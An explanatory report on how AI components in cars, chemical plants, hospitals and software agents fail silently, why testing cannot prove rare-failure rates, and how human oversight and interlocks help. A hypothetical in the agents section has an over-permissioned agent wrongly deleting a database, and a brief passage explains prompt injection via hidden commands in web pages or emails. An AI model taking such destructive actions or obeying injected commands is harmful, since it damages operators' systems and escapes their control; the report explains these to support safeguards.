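# Risks of deployed AI in engineering: how systems fail, who answers for it, and what human oversight can do

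## What changes when AI becomes part of an engineered system?

Cars, chemical plants, medical devices and the software behind websites now use artificial intelligence (AI), and engineers also use it to design things and check their designs. Nearly all of it is machine learning. Developers give a program examples or let it practise on a simulated task, rather than writing out its rules, and an algorithm adjusts the program until its outputs score well. An *AI component* is a part of an engineered system that learned its behaviour in this way.

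Many systems that use AI components are *safety-critical*, meaning that their failure could harm people, property or the environment. Engineers have long experience of making such systems safe. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of commercial jets. At the 2022 accident rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident. The methods behind that record depend on a written description of what each part is supposed to do. Nobody can write a complete description for an AI component, and this causes many of the problems with these components.

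### Conventional engineering and its vocabulary

The gas in a pressurized tank is a *hazard*, a possible source of harm. Its *risk* depends on how often it would cause harm and how severe that harm would be. Engineers call the tank safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates, so a safe system can still hurt somebody.

To reduce the risk, the designers add a relief valve with a controller and specify that the valve must open within half a second when the pressure passes 8 bar. They can then check the controller's code against the specification and test it at 7.9 and 8.1 bar. If the valve stays shut at 8.1 bar, this is clearly a *failure*, meaning that a part has stopped doing what the system needs it to do. A valve can stick shut or stick open, and engineers list each such *failure mode* and work out its consequences. They draw the whole process as a V, which runs down from requirements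 through design to code and back up through tests.

*Redundancy* means having a second way to do the same job, such as another valve, or a radar beside a camera. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument holds only within the system's *operational design domain*, the conditions it is designed for. For a car, these might be daytime driving on motorways in good weather.

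A system can cause harm without failing. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, deals with systems that work as intended but meet a situation they can't handle. This happens easily with AI components because their intended behavior is not fully written down.

### Specification by example

Suppose the part has to find pedestrians in camera images. No engineer can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which is the main reason for using machine learning. So the developers collect images, and people draw a box around every pedestrian in them. A training algorithm then adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the model to reduce a *loss function*, which measures the model's errors on those images. The loss rarely reaches zero, and even if it did, the model could still make errors on new images.

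In conventional design, each component has a written functional specification. The National Academies point out that for a learned component, the set of training examples is the specification. This set is always incomplete, since nobody training a pedestrian detector can collect every combination of street, light, clothing and posture. To cover the gaps, developers assume smoothness, meaning that an input between two known ones should get an output between theirs. Some learning methods satisfy this assumption poorly. Testers can count the model's errors on a fresh set of labelled images, but they have no definition of "pedestrian" to check the model against.

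Written specifications have gaps too, but an engineer can read a requirement and notice that it leaves out icy roads. Finding the missing case in ten million photographs is much harder. Inspecting the model for gaps does not help much either, because engineers can see that a large network picks out useful features of an image but cannot readily tell what those features are or where they stop applying. This is what people mean when they call such a component opaque.

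The best image classifier that the National Academies cite labels 97.0 percent of pictures correctly on ImageNet, a standard test collection, while a common baseline for a safety-critical system is one error in a billion. The comparison is loose because the first figure counts pictures and the second, in most safety standards, counts dangerous failures per hour of operation. Still, the gap is wide enough to support the committee's conclusion that designers must find the missing reliability somewhere other than in the component.

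Redundancy can greatly reduce missed detections, but it has limits. If a camera system misses 3 percent of obstacles and a radar system independently misses 3 percent, both miss the same obstacle only 0.09 percent of the time (0.03 × 0.03). Getting that rate below one in a billion would take six such independent systems. Real sensors are not independent, since heavy rain can degrade several of them at once, and the calculation does not cover false alarms. Designers therefore also make the rest of the system cautious. When a car's vision component cannot identify something 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down and approach it to give the component a better view.

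### Where AI sits

That car is an example of AI that *perceives*. Its AI component turns camera pixels into a list of objects and their positions, and other parts of the car plan a path and turn the wheels. An error in the list causes damage only when those other parts act on it.

AI can also *control* equipment directly. At a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, the chemical company ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, in a distillation column. Control-room staff used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the level in the column steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), engineers trained a model by trial and error, guided by rewards, on a simulator built from plant data. For six months, staff reviewed the model's recommendations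 and manually entered the ones they accepted. After that, the model set the valves itself, including for 35 consecutive days in early 2022. Yokogawa (2023), which developed the system with ENEOS, announced that ENEOS had formally adopted it after a field test of almost a year.

Yoshiro Sakura, production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, reports that the plant uses about 40 percent less steam under AI control than under manual control, and that the model has caused no problems in more than four years of routine operation. Yokogawa sponsored the article containing these figures, so they come from interested parties. The design is instructive whatever the exact savings. Fixed rules limited what the model could do, the plant's existing alarms and interlocks (devices that block dangerous combinations of actions) stayed on, and staff could switch the AI off.

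A component that *advises* leaves the action to a person. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital tool that scans CT images of the head, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist or emergency doctor then decides what to do. Even this seemingly mild role can lead to harm, because people act on advice. The textbook chapter *Safety* describes medical software that suggests an unsafe radiation treatment to a physician.

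Last, AI can *act through software*. An *agent* is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic examined nearly a million actions taken by its customers' agents. Almost half were in software engineering, and some deployed bug fixes to live web applications, changing those systems while people were using them.

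One site may use AI in several of these positions. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) issued with partners in December 2025, describes AI in local controllers, in quality monitoring, in predicting when machines need maintenance, and in recommendations to staff. In practice, these uses differ in how much time passes between a wrong output and its effect, and in whether a person can intervene before then. The agencies warn that where AI influences control directly, a problem can escalate before staff know about it.

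### What the person is there to do

The car industry has the best-known scale of human involvement. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering society SAE, runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). The most important contrast is between Levels 2 and 4. A Level 2 feature steers and controls speed, but the human must watch the road constantly and take over when necessary. According to SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals". A Level 4 feature operates only within its operational design domain, where it drives by itself and does not require the person in the seat to take over.

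The level applies to whichever feature is switched on, so one car can operate at different levels on a single trip. It also describes the role the human is meant to play, regardless of what they actually do, so a driver who neglects to watch the road is still the driver. This is a reasonable way to write a standard, but it leaves open whether people can do what the role requires.

Outside cars, people use "human in the loop" to describe several different arrangements. At Yokkaichi, staff at first approved each action before it took effect. Later they watched the running system and could stop it, but a wrong action could take effect before they intervened, and they could limit the damage only if they noticed in time. In the hospital, a senior radiologist may also review recorded diagnoses afterwards. This can correct the record and improve the tool, but it may come too late for the patient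 whose scan the tool misread.

The way users oversee an AI agent can change as they gain experience with it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked the user to approve each action by default. New users approved all actions automatically in roughly 20 percent of sessions, rising to more than 40 percent by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to actively monitoring the agent. That may be right, but the interruption rate doesn't show whether users stepped in at the right moments.

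In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default way to approve Claude Code's actions on most individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The check blocks actions it classifies as risky, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

All of these arrangements can count as *human oversight*, but the mere presence of a person does not. Gaube and colleagues define it as a deliberate effort by people to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular job. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has assigned the work to particular people and trained them for it. One or more people must monitor the system and its outputs, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. They need enough understanding to see that something is wrong and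 the actual power to change it. The work may be spread across several people and organisations, with some watching single outputs and others following trends or compliance. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a signature on a form is very little evidence of effective oversight.

### Who takes part in a deployment

The hospital tool also shows that a deployment can involve several parties. A *model supplier* trains the model, and an *integrator* connects it to the scanners and the image archive. The hospital is the *operator*, which runs the system day to day, and the radiologist is the *supervisor*. A *regulator* sets the conditions for selling or using the product. One party may fill two of these roles. A carmaker can train its own models and build them into its cars, and the owner of a Level 2 car both operates and supervises it.

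No single party sees the whole system. Anthropic acknowledges that it has limited visibility into the systems customers build on its models, and it cannot tell whether a person later checks an agent's work. An operator may know just as little about the inner workings of what it has bought. Some industrial equipment now comes with AI built in, and CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plant owners to require vendors by contract to give explicit details of it. The agencies also advise owners to define the roles of manufacturer, equipment supplier and integrator clearly, to avoid confusion over responsibility after an incident.

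Opacity makes such confusion more likely. After an accident with the relief valve, investigators can compare the controller with its specification. When an AI component fails, there may be no faulty line of code to find. The supplier can then point to the integrator's sensors, the integrator to the hospital's unusual patients, and the hospital to the radiologist. In the worst case, this leaves what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems no person can fairly be held responsible.

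Unclear responsibility in turn weakens supervision. Gaube and colleagues used their framework to write down who did what in an AI system for hiring, and found a risk that responsibility would become unclear between two official overseers. Weak supervision then makes the component harder to understand, because unnoticed errors leave no record of how it fails. Staff who rely on it can also lose the manual skills needed to run the equipment without it. Each of these links is plausible and some are supported by evidence, but their combined effect will vary between deployments.

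ENEOS tried to avoid this by training the model further when its engineers could not easily explain its behaviour, and by giving staff half a year to get used to it before it controlled any valves. The small task, one column with two valves, also helped. A carmaker selling a Level 2 system cannot make the task that small, and the person supervising the system is a customer rather than one of its own staff.

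## How do AI components fail, and why do failures go unnoticed?

A supervisor can step in only after noticing that something is wrong. In a conventional plant, alarms help by going off when a pressure leaves its normal range, a signal drops out or a program stops responding. An AI component can make a serious mistake without any of these things happening. A pedestrian detector that misses a pedestrian still sends its list of objects on time and in the right format. A wrong output that looks normal and triggers no alarm is called a *silent failure*.

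One reason AI failures go unnoticed is that most AI components always give an answer. Many of these components are neural networks, models made of layers of simple calculations. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) explains that most neural networks that sort inputs into classes give a best-effort result and have no default "don't know" output. Such a network will assign even an entirely new kind of input to one of its existing classes.

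Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, point out that organisations rarely adopt a system at scale if it looks broken. The faults that survive into daily use therefore tend to be the ones nobody saw during trials. The paper is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common unnoticed failures are.

### When conditions change

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and the conditions in which it is used. The National Academies list three causes. The training data may contain very few examples from part of the operational design domain, such as stop signs in heavy snow. The developers may have trained the model on a simulator that differs from reality, or the mix of cases may change.

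A change in the mix of inputs is the hardest of these to spot, because no single input looks strange. Training reduces the total error, so a model that handles common cases well can score well even if it handles rare ones badly. Suppose an inspection model misses 2 percent of scratches and 30 percent of hairline cracks, and cracks make up 1 percent of all defects. Overall, it misses 2.3 percent of defects. Then the factory changes its steel supplier, and cracks rise to 20 percent of defects. The model now misses 7.6 percent, and it reports each part with a missed crack as sound. Something similar happens when a rural hospital uses a medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital.

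Gradual shift after deployment is called *drift*. Lenses get dirty, pipes foul and new kinds of vehicle appear on the road, while the model stays as it was when training ended. Alarms with fixed limits are poor at catching drift because each day's change is small. Tracking the model's accuracy would work better, but this requires correct answers to compare with, and many deployments produce few of them. A hospital may learn that its scanning tool missed a bleed only if somebody re-reads the scan or the patient comes back.

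A system could instead check for itself whether it is still within its operational design domain. A car limited to motorways in good weather might use satellite positioning to identify the road and a camera to look for fog. But if an AI component has to recognise the fog, the check will sometimes be wrong as well.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can also learn a cue that happened to accompany the right answer in its training data. The National Academies mention a system that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Tests on held-back pictures from the same collection don't reveal the problem, because the bears in those pictures are standing in snow too.

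In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used a public collection of product photographs to build a simple defect detector for industrial inspection. It stores images of good items and measures how far each new image differs from the closest stored ones. The detector missed 4 percent of defective items. They then changed only how the photographs were resized beforehand, using a better method that smooths jagged edges, and the miss rate rose to 26 percent. The detector had been relying partly on very fine detail, much of it in the irrelevant background, and the better method removed that detail. Every item's difference score fell, so more defective items fell below the threshold for flagging a defect.

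An engineer updating an image library would have had no reason to expect this failure, because the pictures improved and the software ran normally. On a real production line, the most visible effect would have been fewer rejected items, which would look like an improvement.

The same team built a classifier to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, on top of a large model that other researchers had trained on medical images. Its overall accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6 percent, but in the more varied of its two image sources it wrongly flagged 40 percent of the X-rays without COVID-19. The underlying model treated X-rays as similar partly because of text printed on them. A flaw like this in a supplier's model can pass into every product that integrators build on it.

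### Models that test alike

Training usually starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers lead to different models. Many of these models may do equally well on the test data, so developers can't use that data to choose between them. This is called *underspecification*.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models differed only in the random numbers used at the start of the last training stage. They scored about the same on the standard test set, but their scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. Scores vary more on small samples, and the new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test. However, a statistical test suggested that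 sample size was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007).

The team found the same pattern in ordinary image recognition. Pairs of models that differed only in their random start disagreed on 24.5 percent of standard test pictures and on 50.9 percent of pictures from a collection that other researchers had gathered differently. Some of that increase occurs because the second collection is harder, so every model makes more errors on it.

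Retraining a model with the same code and data produces a different model. The new model may pass the same acceptance test as the old one but behave differently on images from a hospital's new camera.

### Confidence scores

Many models attach a confidence score to each output, and designers use these scores to decide when a person should review the output. A model is *calibrated* if its scores match how often it is right. For example, 90 percent of the outputs it gives with 90 percent confidence should be correct.

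Suppose an inspection model passes 100 welds with 95 percent confidence in each. If the model is calibrated, about five of them are bad. If 20 are bad, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 15 percentage points (95 − 80). If the factory sends a weld to a human inspector only when the model's confidence is below 90 percent, nobody checks these welds, and 20 bad ones leave the factory when the managers expected about five.

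The *Brier score* measures this kind of error. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. For the welds, the score is (80 × 0.05² + 20 × 0.95²) / 100, or about 0.18. A model that gave 80 percent confidence for each weld, matching its actual accuracy, would score 0.16.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used this score on 15 language models, the text-generating models behind chatbots. They asked 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Guessing at random and reporting 25 percent confidence would score 0.1875 on average. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, but five models did worse than the guessing baseline. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones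 from the same family. Newer models did not always improve on older ones, so a good result for one model says little about its successor.

On harder work, a model's estimate of its own chance of success can be far too high. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose unsolved problems in one field of mathematics that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of solving. For the 87 problems that proved suitable, its average estimate was 61.7 percent, but it solved only nine, or 10.3 percent. Estimates that are badly wrong as probabilities can still help people decide where to look first. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75 percent or higher, compared with five of the other 70, though these are small numbers from one model and one field.

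A model's confidence is not always a reliable guide to whether its answer is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on judging the ages of authors. For five of them, confidence either was unrelated to whether their answers were right or tended to be higher when they were wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found a milder problem in question answering. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98 percent confidence but was right about 82 percent of the time, while the confidence of Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to its accuracy on the easier version of the test.

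Training is part of the explanation. Xie and colleagues, cited in the study of authors' ages, found that models trained to imitate examples tend to have calibrated confidence, while training for rewards makes them overconfident. A language model's stated confidence is also generated text, like the rest of its answer. According to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), training on text teaches a model how people talk when they feel sure, but not how reliable those people are.

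### Omissions and plausible falsehoods

A detector lists and scores only what it finds, so its output gives no sign of what it has missed. In April 2026, driverless cars run by the US company Waymo drove past ramp closure signs into planned motorway construction zones in Phoenix six times. Waymo reported in a recall notice to the US road safety regulator (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026) that the cars had not recognised the signs. A car that misses a closure sign has the same information as a car on an open road, so its software has nothing that would trigger an alarm. Likewise, a hospital tool that overlooks a bleed leaves the scan unmarked, and a hospital that double-checks only marked scans will never find the error.

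Language models make errors that look like good work. They generate text that is likely to follow the text so far, and this is often but not always true. A model asked for the maximum load on a bolt may give a wrong figure that has the right units, is a sensible size and comes with the clause number of a real standard. Software that checks the format and range will accept it. When Khaitan and colleagues asked a model for unsolved problems, it listed five that mathematicians had already solved in published work.

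Developers often reduce these errors by having the model look up documents before it answers. According to Kasneci and Kasneci, this can itself create misplaced confidence, because citing a document makes a conclusion seem authoritative even when the cited passage does not support it. Doubts can also disappear as a tentative draft becomes a polished report.

Stricter checks help, but only with the property they check, so software can pass every test and still not do what the customer needs. Khaitan and colleagues verified the model's solutions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Two of the verified answers still failed to solve the intended problem, because the written version of each problem lacked a condition. One version allowed a certain quantity to be zero, in which case the equation no longer imposed any real constraint.

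### Agents with more access than the job needs

Once a model can act through software, a wrong conclusion can become a wrong action. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a failing test and gives it an engineer's account with full permissions, since this is quicker than setting up a restricted one. The agent wrongly concludes that an old database is causing the failure and deletes it. The company's access controls allow this because the account has permission to delete databases, and in the log it looks like a routine deletion by a valid user.

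An attacker can also make an AI agent fail through *prompt injection*, which means hiding a command in a web page or an email that the agent reads. The agent may carry out the command because many AI systems do not reliably separate their instructions from the material they are working on.

Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that the model only propose actions and that something outside it decide whether to authorise them. Low-risk actions could go ahead automatically, while others would need a person's confirmation or, at the highest risk, an independent check. The interlocks at the ENEOS plant work on the same principle. Their designers only had to decide which actions to block, without predicting every mistake the model might make.

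### Faults between working parts

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because some had driven past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing or their stop arms out. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had slowed or stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The feature then worked as designed and moved the car past the bus.

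Waymo does not say in the filing whether machine learning produced the prediction method or the feature. Its remedy stops the car from prioritizing "avoid blocking others" over "stay still for a school bus". Two hand-written rules can conflict in the same way, so the published cause is a fault of automation in general, not specifically of AI.

No alarm would have caught this fault, because every sensor was working and each step followed from the one before. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025 after its investigators found a media report of a Waymo car passing a school bus in Atlanta on September 22. Waymo says the first known event happened that same day and that its own field monitoring found it. Its engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in the rate of such events, and all the vehicles had a fix by November 17. Waymo knows of 12 traffic citations and no collisions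 related to the fault. A single car passing a bus could have been an isolated error, and only records from the whole fleet revealed the pattern.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators at the NTSB, describes an event in Austin on January 12, 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a human remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The investigators have not yet determined a probable cause. They are also investigating another event in Austin on March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

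In a different Waymo recall, the failure came after the car had detected the hazard. On April 20, 2026, a car detected potentially impassable flood water on a 40 mph road and slowed down but did not stop, so better recognition of water would not have solved the problem. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

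Designers can look for such faults by following each output to the component that uses it. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a component that shows a green light when a value is above 50 percent and a red light otherwise. If the value hovers around 50, the light keeps flipping. A second component that reacts to every flip can make things worse, while one that waits for a clear change before responding removes the problem. Sometimes a person uses the output instead. In a hypothetical example from the paper, an AI tool for air traffic controllers keeps changing its recommended landing order, and controllers may then start to ignore it or follow it without understanding why.

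### Why copies fail together

Redundancy works well for parts that wear out, since two valves seldom stick at the same moment. But two copies of a model have the same weights, so they normally make the same mistake on the same image. If a detector misses 3 percent of obstacles, adding a second copy that uses the same camera leaves the miss rate at 3 percent. Giving the second copy its own camera helps a little because it sees a slightly different picture, but neither copy can recognise a kind of obstacle that the model never learned.

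Many vehicles in a fleet can make the same mistake at about the same time. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into motorway lanes with active construction. In its filing with NHTSA, Waymo said that all 3,871 recalled vehicles had the defect.

Using different models helps, but less than it would if they failed independently. Suppose two detectors each miss 3 percent of obstacles, and half of those misses happen in scenes where both fail, such as driving into a low sun. Together they miss at least 1.5 percent, more than 16 times the 0.09 percent expected if their failures were independent.

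Software engineers encountered this problem long before modern AI. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, among the 24 versions in their experiment that failed, simultaneous failures were significantly more common than they would be if the versions failed independently. Programmers with similar training tend to misread a specification in the same way.

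Programs written by language models also tend to share failures. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), majority voting among several AI-written versions of a program brought less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. For all twelve models, adding versions from different models helped more than adding versions from the same one. In perception, *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) gives preliminary evidence that neural networks can make related errors even when they use different sources of data. According to the paper, this does not directly apply to sensors as physically different as cameras and radar, which remain the more promising way to add redundancy.

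### Two kinds of opacity

When people call an AI component opaque, they may mean that engineers cannot read the rule it follows, or that operators cannot tell when it has left the conditions it handles well. Either problem can occur without the other. Kauffmann and colleagues' defect detector uses a one-line formula that any engineer could read, yet nobody on a production line would have seen its miss rate rise. A large network that nobody can read would be far easier to supervise if it reliably signalled when it had left the conditions it handles well.

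*Interpretability* research, which studies how models arrive at their outputs, mainly helps engineers. Kauffmann and colleagues traced models' scores back to the parts of the image that contributed to them. They found that the detector relied on fine background detail and the X-ray model on printed text, without having to guess these false cues in advance. Someone still has to examine the results and judge that a cue is irrelevant, which is easy for printed text but harder for a subtle texture. The technique also works only when someone runs it, so it doesn't raise an alarm by itself if conditions change later. Showing explanations to operators helps less. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed the experiments in July 2026 and concluded that explanations do not reliably lead people to rely on a system only as much as its accuracy warrants.

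Uncertainty estimates are meant to help operators judge when to trust a model's output. With *temperature scaling*, developers use a single number to adjust all of a model's confidence scores until they match its accuracy on data held back from training. For the welds, this would lower 95 percent confidence to about 80. *Conformal* methods instead return a set of possible answers, large enough to include the right one in, say, 95 percent of cases. A large set indicates high uncertainty. Both methods rely on the earlier data resembling the data the model now receives, and calibration on familiar data may not carry over to new data. In a study by D'Amour and colleagues, two retinal models had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

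*Novelty detectors* try to recognise unfamiliar inputs directly, by comparing the model's internal description of a new input with its descriptions of known ones. The National Academies warn that a network learns to describe only what its training task required. If it learned to sort vehicles by shape, it may record nothing about their loads, so the detector may not distinguish a lorry leaking chemicals from any other lorry. More varied training data reduces this risk but can't rule it out.

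An imperfect confidence score is still useful if the people relying on it keep checking it. A factory's inspectors could examine the welds with the lowest scores, along with a random sample of those the model passed with high confidence. Without that sample, the managers could not learn that 20 of the 100 welds were bad.

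## Can testing show in advance that an AI component is safe enough?

If 20 in 100 of the welds a model passes are bad, a factory that re-inspects a sample of them will soon find out. Failures that could kill somebody have to be far rarer, and the rarer a failure must be, the more testing it takes to show that it is rare enough.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose every test has the same chance *p* of ending in failure. The chance of passing one test is 1 − *p*, and the chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of *p* or worse with 95 percent confidence, engineers need enough tests that such a bad system would pass them all at most 5 percent of the time:

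(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For another confidence level *C*, 1 − *C* replaces 0.05. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so *n* is roughly 3/*p*. Ruling out a failure rate of one weld in 100 takes 299 good welds in a row, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million. If one weld fails during the test, *n* rises to about 4.7/*p*.

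Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to US roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. If the cars caused 20 percent fewer deaths, a test would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years of driving by the same fleet, to have an 80 percent chance of showing it. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries takes only 161 million miles.

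Industrial requirements can be stricter. If a plant is allowed one dangerous failure per hundred million hours, it would have to run for 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years, without one to show that it meets this limit. At NASA, Butler and Finelli (1993) worked through a similar case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Ten copies running side by side would take 114,000 years on average to produce their first failure. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is fairly modest.

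Finding and fixing bugs does not solve the problem, because each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before and so takes longer to find. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which testers removed six bugs from a program, reducing its failure rate from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

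Systems that make decisions slowly are easier to test if a computer can run the tests quickly. Suppose the plant's controller makes one decision every 15 minutes. The requirement then allows one dangerous decision in 400 million, and ruling out a higher rate takes 1.2 billion tests without a dangerous decision. At a tenth of a second per test, ten computers could finish in under five months. This doesn't help with a flight control system, which processes ten or more inputs every second. The plant's test results are only as reliable as the simulation that supplies the tests.

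### Why old miles may not count

The 3/*p* rule assumes that test conditions match those in use, that the tests are independent and that the software stays the same.

Distribution shift breaks the first assumption. A clean record on dry streets in Phoenix is little evidence that a car will drive safely in snow. The second assumption fails because all the cars in a fleet run the same model. A car that handles a junction once will probably handle it again in similar light, so 10,000 such trips are not 10,000 independent trials. Failures also repeat across a fleet, as when seven Waymo cars drove into closed motorway lanes on a single day.

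The third assumption causes the most trouble, because developers of AI components keep updating them. Strictly speaking, a new version starts with no record. Waymo's driverless mileage grew by about 12 million miles a month between the end of 2024 and June 2026. At that pace, one version would have to stay unchanged for nearly two years to cover 275 million miles.

Engineers can reasonably argue that most of the old evidence still holds after a small change, but they need some reason to believe that the change's effects stay small. The release behind Waymo's school-bus fault shows how far those effects can spread. The argument is even weaker for a retrained model, because retraining alone can change how it behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

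### Simulation, scenarios and proofs

Developers can create rare events in tests instead of waiting for them to happen. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 driving system, in simulation and on a test track in Michigan. It showed 6 of the 14 driving competencies they tested for. It crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The team also found dangerous situations that they had not known about.

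It can take little testing to show that a system is unsafe. At that crash rate, a few thousand miles are enough, even if the simulated traffic is not very realistic. A clean result on the same tests would be much harder to interpret, because the simulator might leave out the situations the system handles badly.

The National Academies describe how to build the whole development process around scenarios. Developers divide the operational design domain into situations, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing. For each one, they set an accuracy target and specify the training data needed to reach it. Situations where an error would do more harm get stricter targets. Having a separate target for each situation keeps a good average from hiding errors on rare cases. The National Academies also want a separate team to collect the test data, and suggest having several teams write the requirements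 independently to see whether they agree.

A catalogue of test scenarios leaves out whatever nobody thought of. Developers can hold back some unusual objects from training and check whether a novelty detector flags them. The result predicts future performance only if the unfamiliar objects on the road resemble the ones held back, and nobody can check that before deployment.

*Formal methods* use mathematical proof to show that a program has some property for every input in a defined range. For image classifiers, the available proofs cover narrow properties, such as the answer staying the same when the pixels change by less than a set amount, and the methods do not scale to large networks. Even with better provers, an engineer who cannot define a pedestrian in terms of pixels cannot formally state, let alone prove, that a detector finds every pedestrian. Proofs are more useful for the conventional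 parts around a model. For example, an interlock that cuts off the supply when the pressure exceeds 8 bar has a short specification, and engineers can prove that it will do this whatever the model recommends.

The same difficulty weakens the traditional practice of listing failure modes. For a relief valve the list is short, and engineers know from records of similar valves how often each failure occurs. A pedestrian detector's wrong outputs are just as easy to list, since it can miss a person, report one who isn't there, or put one in the wrong place. But the circumstances that lead to each error are hard to list, and may include low sun, an unusual costume or a new method of resizing images. Without a list of those circumstances, engineers can estimate how often an error will happen only by testing, so the 3/*p* rule applies again.

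### Combining the evidence

A safety case can reduce testing by splitting a large claim into smaller ones. Suppose a car is allowed to miss at most one obstacle in a million. Showing this by testing the whole car would take three million obstacles without a miss. But if the camera and the radar each miss no more than one in 1,000, and their misses are independent, the car meets the target. About 3,000 tests of each without a miss would support the two smaller claims.

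The saving in tests depends entirely on the two parts failing independently. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates, because engineers would have to observe how often both parts fail together, which takes about as many tests as they had hoped to avoid. Engineers therefore have to argue for independence on other grounds. For instance, radar does not need daylight, so darkness should not disable both sensors, though heavy rain might.

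Standards now call for structured arguments of this kind. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case that covers design decisions, risk assessments, tests and safeguards. Under ISO 21448, carmakers look for hazards that arise even when nothing fails. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is specific to AI in road vehicles, and the EU's aviation safety agency proposed its first detailed specifications for AI in November 2025. A standard gives developers a method for building the argument, but someone still has to judge whether the evidence is enough.

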